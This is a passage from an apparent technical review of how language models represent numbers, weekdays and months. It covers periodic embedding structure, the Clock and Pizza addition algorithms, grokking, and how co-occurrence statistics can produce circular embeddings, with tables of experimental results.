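| GPT-2-XL, fine-tuned | Pretrained | 99.74% |
| GPT-2-XL, trained from scratch | Random at the start | 94.44% |
| GPT-2-small, trained from scratch | Random at the start | 53.95% |
| GPT-2-small, all other weights from scratch | Pretrained and frozen | 100% |

The last result held for all five random seeds, and these networks also learned much faster. GPT-2-XL trained from scratch developed no high-frequency peaks in its embeddings, and its wrong answers were off by only one or two.

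Pretrained embeddings help, but this experiment doesn't show which of their properties matters. Besides periodic structure, they contain each number's approximate size, and their scale differs from that of random vectors. Assigning the same vectors to the wrong numbers would be a good control, similar to moving embeddings between addition and multiplication in the small networks.

### Newer models

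In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found much the same structure in the number embeddings of eight newer models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight, which was not true for the embeddings of randomly chosen word pieces.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models add numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the sums correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. They fitted each number's internal vector with a straight line plus circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, a shape they call a helix. To test this fit, they inserted the fitted vector for one number while the model was computing a different sum. This raised the logit of the answer that matched the inserted number by an average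 of up to 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the model's actual vector.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, some MLP layers build a helix for a + b and later ones turn it into the answer. But the Pizza algorithm also produces a circle for a + b. They acknowledge that they could not isolate the step that creates the new helix, so their evidence doesn't establish which algorithm GPT-J uses.

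OLMo 2 32B is an exception to the periodic pattern. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) found little sign of waves in its embeddings, although the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong. Language models can thus add well without clearly periodic embeddings, much as small transformers grokked with frozen random embeddings. The geometry can still help, since adjusting the embeddings of four numbers that did not fit the pattern in Llama 3 1B reduced the error rate on additions involving those numbers from 17.6% to 13.0%.

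### Peaks without usable structure

A peak in the spectrum can arise without anything resembling arithmetic. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system they examined, from old word-embedding methods to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. Representing each number only by how often it occurs in the training text is enough to produce the peaks, probably because writers favour round numbers.

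To test whether this structure was usable, Fu and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify a number's last digit from its embedding. The table gives the classifier's scores, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. All the systems in the table had a clear peak at period 10.

| System | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Transformer trained on ordinary text | 85.4% |
| Transformer that sees only two tokens at a time | 40.6% |
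| Transformer trained with numbers swapped in from other texts | 28.8% |
| Transformer trained with every number replaced by a random draw | Chance |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | Chance |
| Number frequencies alone | Chance |

The random draws preserve how often each number occurs but remove its relation to the surrounding text. How often numbers occur is therefore enough to produce the peaks, while a readable last digit also depends on the nearby words and other numbers.

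The strength at period 10 and its harmonics measures only how far apart the average embeddings for the ten last digits are, not how widely numbers with the same last digit are scattered. The LSTM's embeddings were stronger at period 10 than the transformer's, but the scatter was large enough to hide the differences between digits. A linear classifier can sometimes beat guessing even when the averages coincide, contrary to what Fu and colleagues state. For example, three points at −1, −1 and 2 have the same average as three points at 0, yet a cut at −0.5 classifies five of the six correctly.

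They warn that earlier studies, including one by Nanda and colleagues, inferred modular structure from Fourier spectra. The warning is useful, although Nanda and colleagues also traced the frequencies through the decoder and removed them. The circles in 575-lab's network also had so little scatter that they were easy to see.

The transformer pretrained on ordinary text later learned 6- and 9-digit addition much faster than the one pretrained on random draws, although both had the peaks. The peaks alone therefore probably don't explain why pretrained embeddings improved GPT-2-small's addition.

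### A modular task inside ordinary addition

Ordinary addition can contain a modular task. The Llama 3 tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits, so each token of the answer is the sum of two tokens and a carry, modulo 1000. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, the embeddings developed peaks at the usual periods, and a linear classifier could identify the last digit from them almost perfectly.

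When the sums were small enough for every number to fit into one token, the spectra varied with the random seed and the training method. Under one method, the network grokked with one seed but never generalised with the other. During pretraining on text, by contrast, the peaks and the classifier's scores rose gradually.

The number base also affects the result. In base 15, the classifier could read remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, but in base 16 it could read none. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that 16, unlike 10 and 15, is not a product of smaller numbers without common factors. That can't be the full explanation, because primes aren't either, and networks trained modulo a prime still learn circles. Like those networks, the base-16 network had peaks at seemingly arbitrary frequencies. It may have learned circles that a test for simple remainders would miss.

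### How word statistics produce a circle

Word statistics alone can produce a circle in token embeddings. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues proved this for cyclic concepts such as the months. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (October 2026), Storan, Tolias and Miolane extended the result to other kinds of symmetry, including all finite groups.

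The proof starts from how strongly two words attract each other. Let P_s be the frequency of word s and P_st the frequency with which s and t occur close together. Their attraction is

M_st = (P_st − P_s P_t) / ½(P_st + P_s P_t),

which is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would produce. Simple embedding models such as word2vec approximately place the words along the leading eigenvectors of this matrix, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

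Now number the months from 0 to 11 and suppose that their attraction depends only on the distance between them round the year, so that M_st = C(s − t). January and February then attract each other as strongly as November and December do. The matrix is then circulant. Multiplying it by a wave of frequency k gives

Σ_t C(s − t) e^(2πikt/12) = λ_k e^(2πiks/12), with λ_k = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/12).

The wave is therefore an eigenvector whatever the values of C. Frequencies k and 12 − k have the same eigenvalue, and their waves combine into a cosine and a sine. Apart from a common factor, month t therefore lies at

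√λ_k (cos(2πkt/12), sin(2πkt/12)),

which is a circle of frequency k. The text determines only the size of each circle. For example, suppose that the attraction falls in equal steps from 3 for a month with itself to −3 for months half a year apart, in arbitrary units. Frequency 1 then accounts for 83% of the total variance, and the months lie in calendar order. No step of this argument involves adding anything to a month.

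Real text fits the assumption fairly well. In 17 million words of Wikipedia, Storan and colleagues found that distance around the year explained 87% of the variation in attraction between months. The leading components of the embeddings matched the predicted circles with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled months. Karkada and colleagues still found a circle after removing every co-occurrence of two months, because seasonal words such as "ski" carry the same information. Their proofs cover simple word-embedding models, but the predicted shapes also appear in large language models.

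The same caution applies to irreducible representations. Storan and colleagues analysed the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Transpositions and inversions of these chords form a group with the same structure as the symmetries of a regular 12-sided polygon, and the chord statistics are roughly symmetric under this group. The embeddings consisted mainly of its two-dimensional irreducible representations, although no model had learned to combine the group's elements.

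The theory explains the pattern for months better than the peaks for numbers. If attraction between numbers just fades with distance along the number line, the leading waves have long periods. A peak at period 10 requires another effect, such as extra attraction between numbers with the same last digit.

Attraction between pairs cannot explain the circles in grokked networks either. In the full table for addition modulo p, each first operand occurs exactly once with every second operand and exactly once with every answer, so pair counts favour no frequency. Only the triples of two operands and an answer contain the arithmetic. A circle learned from such a table is therefore better evidence than the circle of months that the task shaped the embeddings.

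### A circle that the model does not rotate

A model can represent weekdays or months in a circle and still be unable to do modular addition with them. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles in GPT-2, but the model solved only 8 of 49 weekday problems such as "two days from Monday" and 10 of 144 similar problems with months. Guessing would get about 7 and 12 right. Llama 3 8B solved 29 of the weekday problems and 143 of the month problems.

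In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues moved the representation of a day or month to another point on its circle and replaced the rest of the vector with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the full vector. The models therefore use the circle, but this does not show that they add by rotating it.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a different method in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. To find the month six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 in base ten and then converts 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of its activity from such questions into ordinary sums, the model never output a month. In over 60% of cases it output the unwrapped total, such as 14 (or 114, since it sometimes added 100).

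Just 28 neurons in one layer do much of this computation for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. They use periods such as 2, 5 and 10, even though months repeat every 12 steps and weekdays every 7. Without these neurons, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%. In the calendar and clock tasks, about 17 of them read the starting point and the number of steps separately and multiply the results, which is closer to the Clock than to the Pizza.

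These findings are compatible with the result of the earlier intervention. The circle stores the month in the question, so moving the point changes the answer, but the model can then convert that month into an ordinary number before adding.

A circle in a grokked network's embeddings likewise doesn't show by itself that the network has learned a group operation. To identify the computation, researchers need a test on which the possible algorithms would produce different results, such as whether the model's intermediate result is 14 or February. In the small networks, pairs of tokens nearly opposite each other on the circle provide such a test for distinguishing the Clock from the Pizza.
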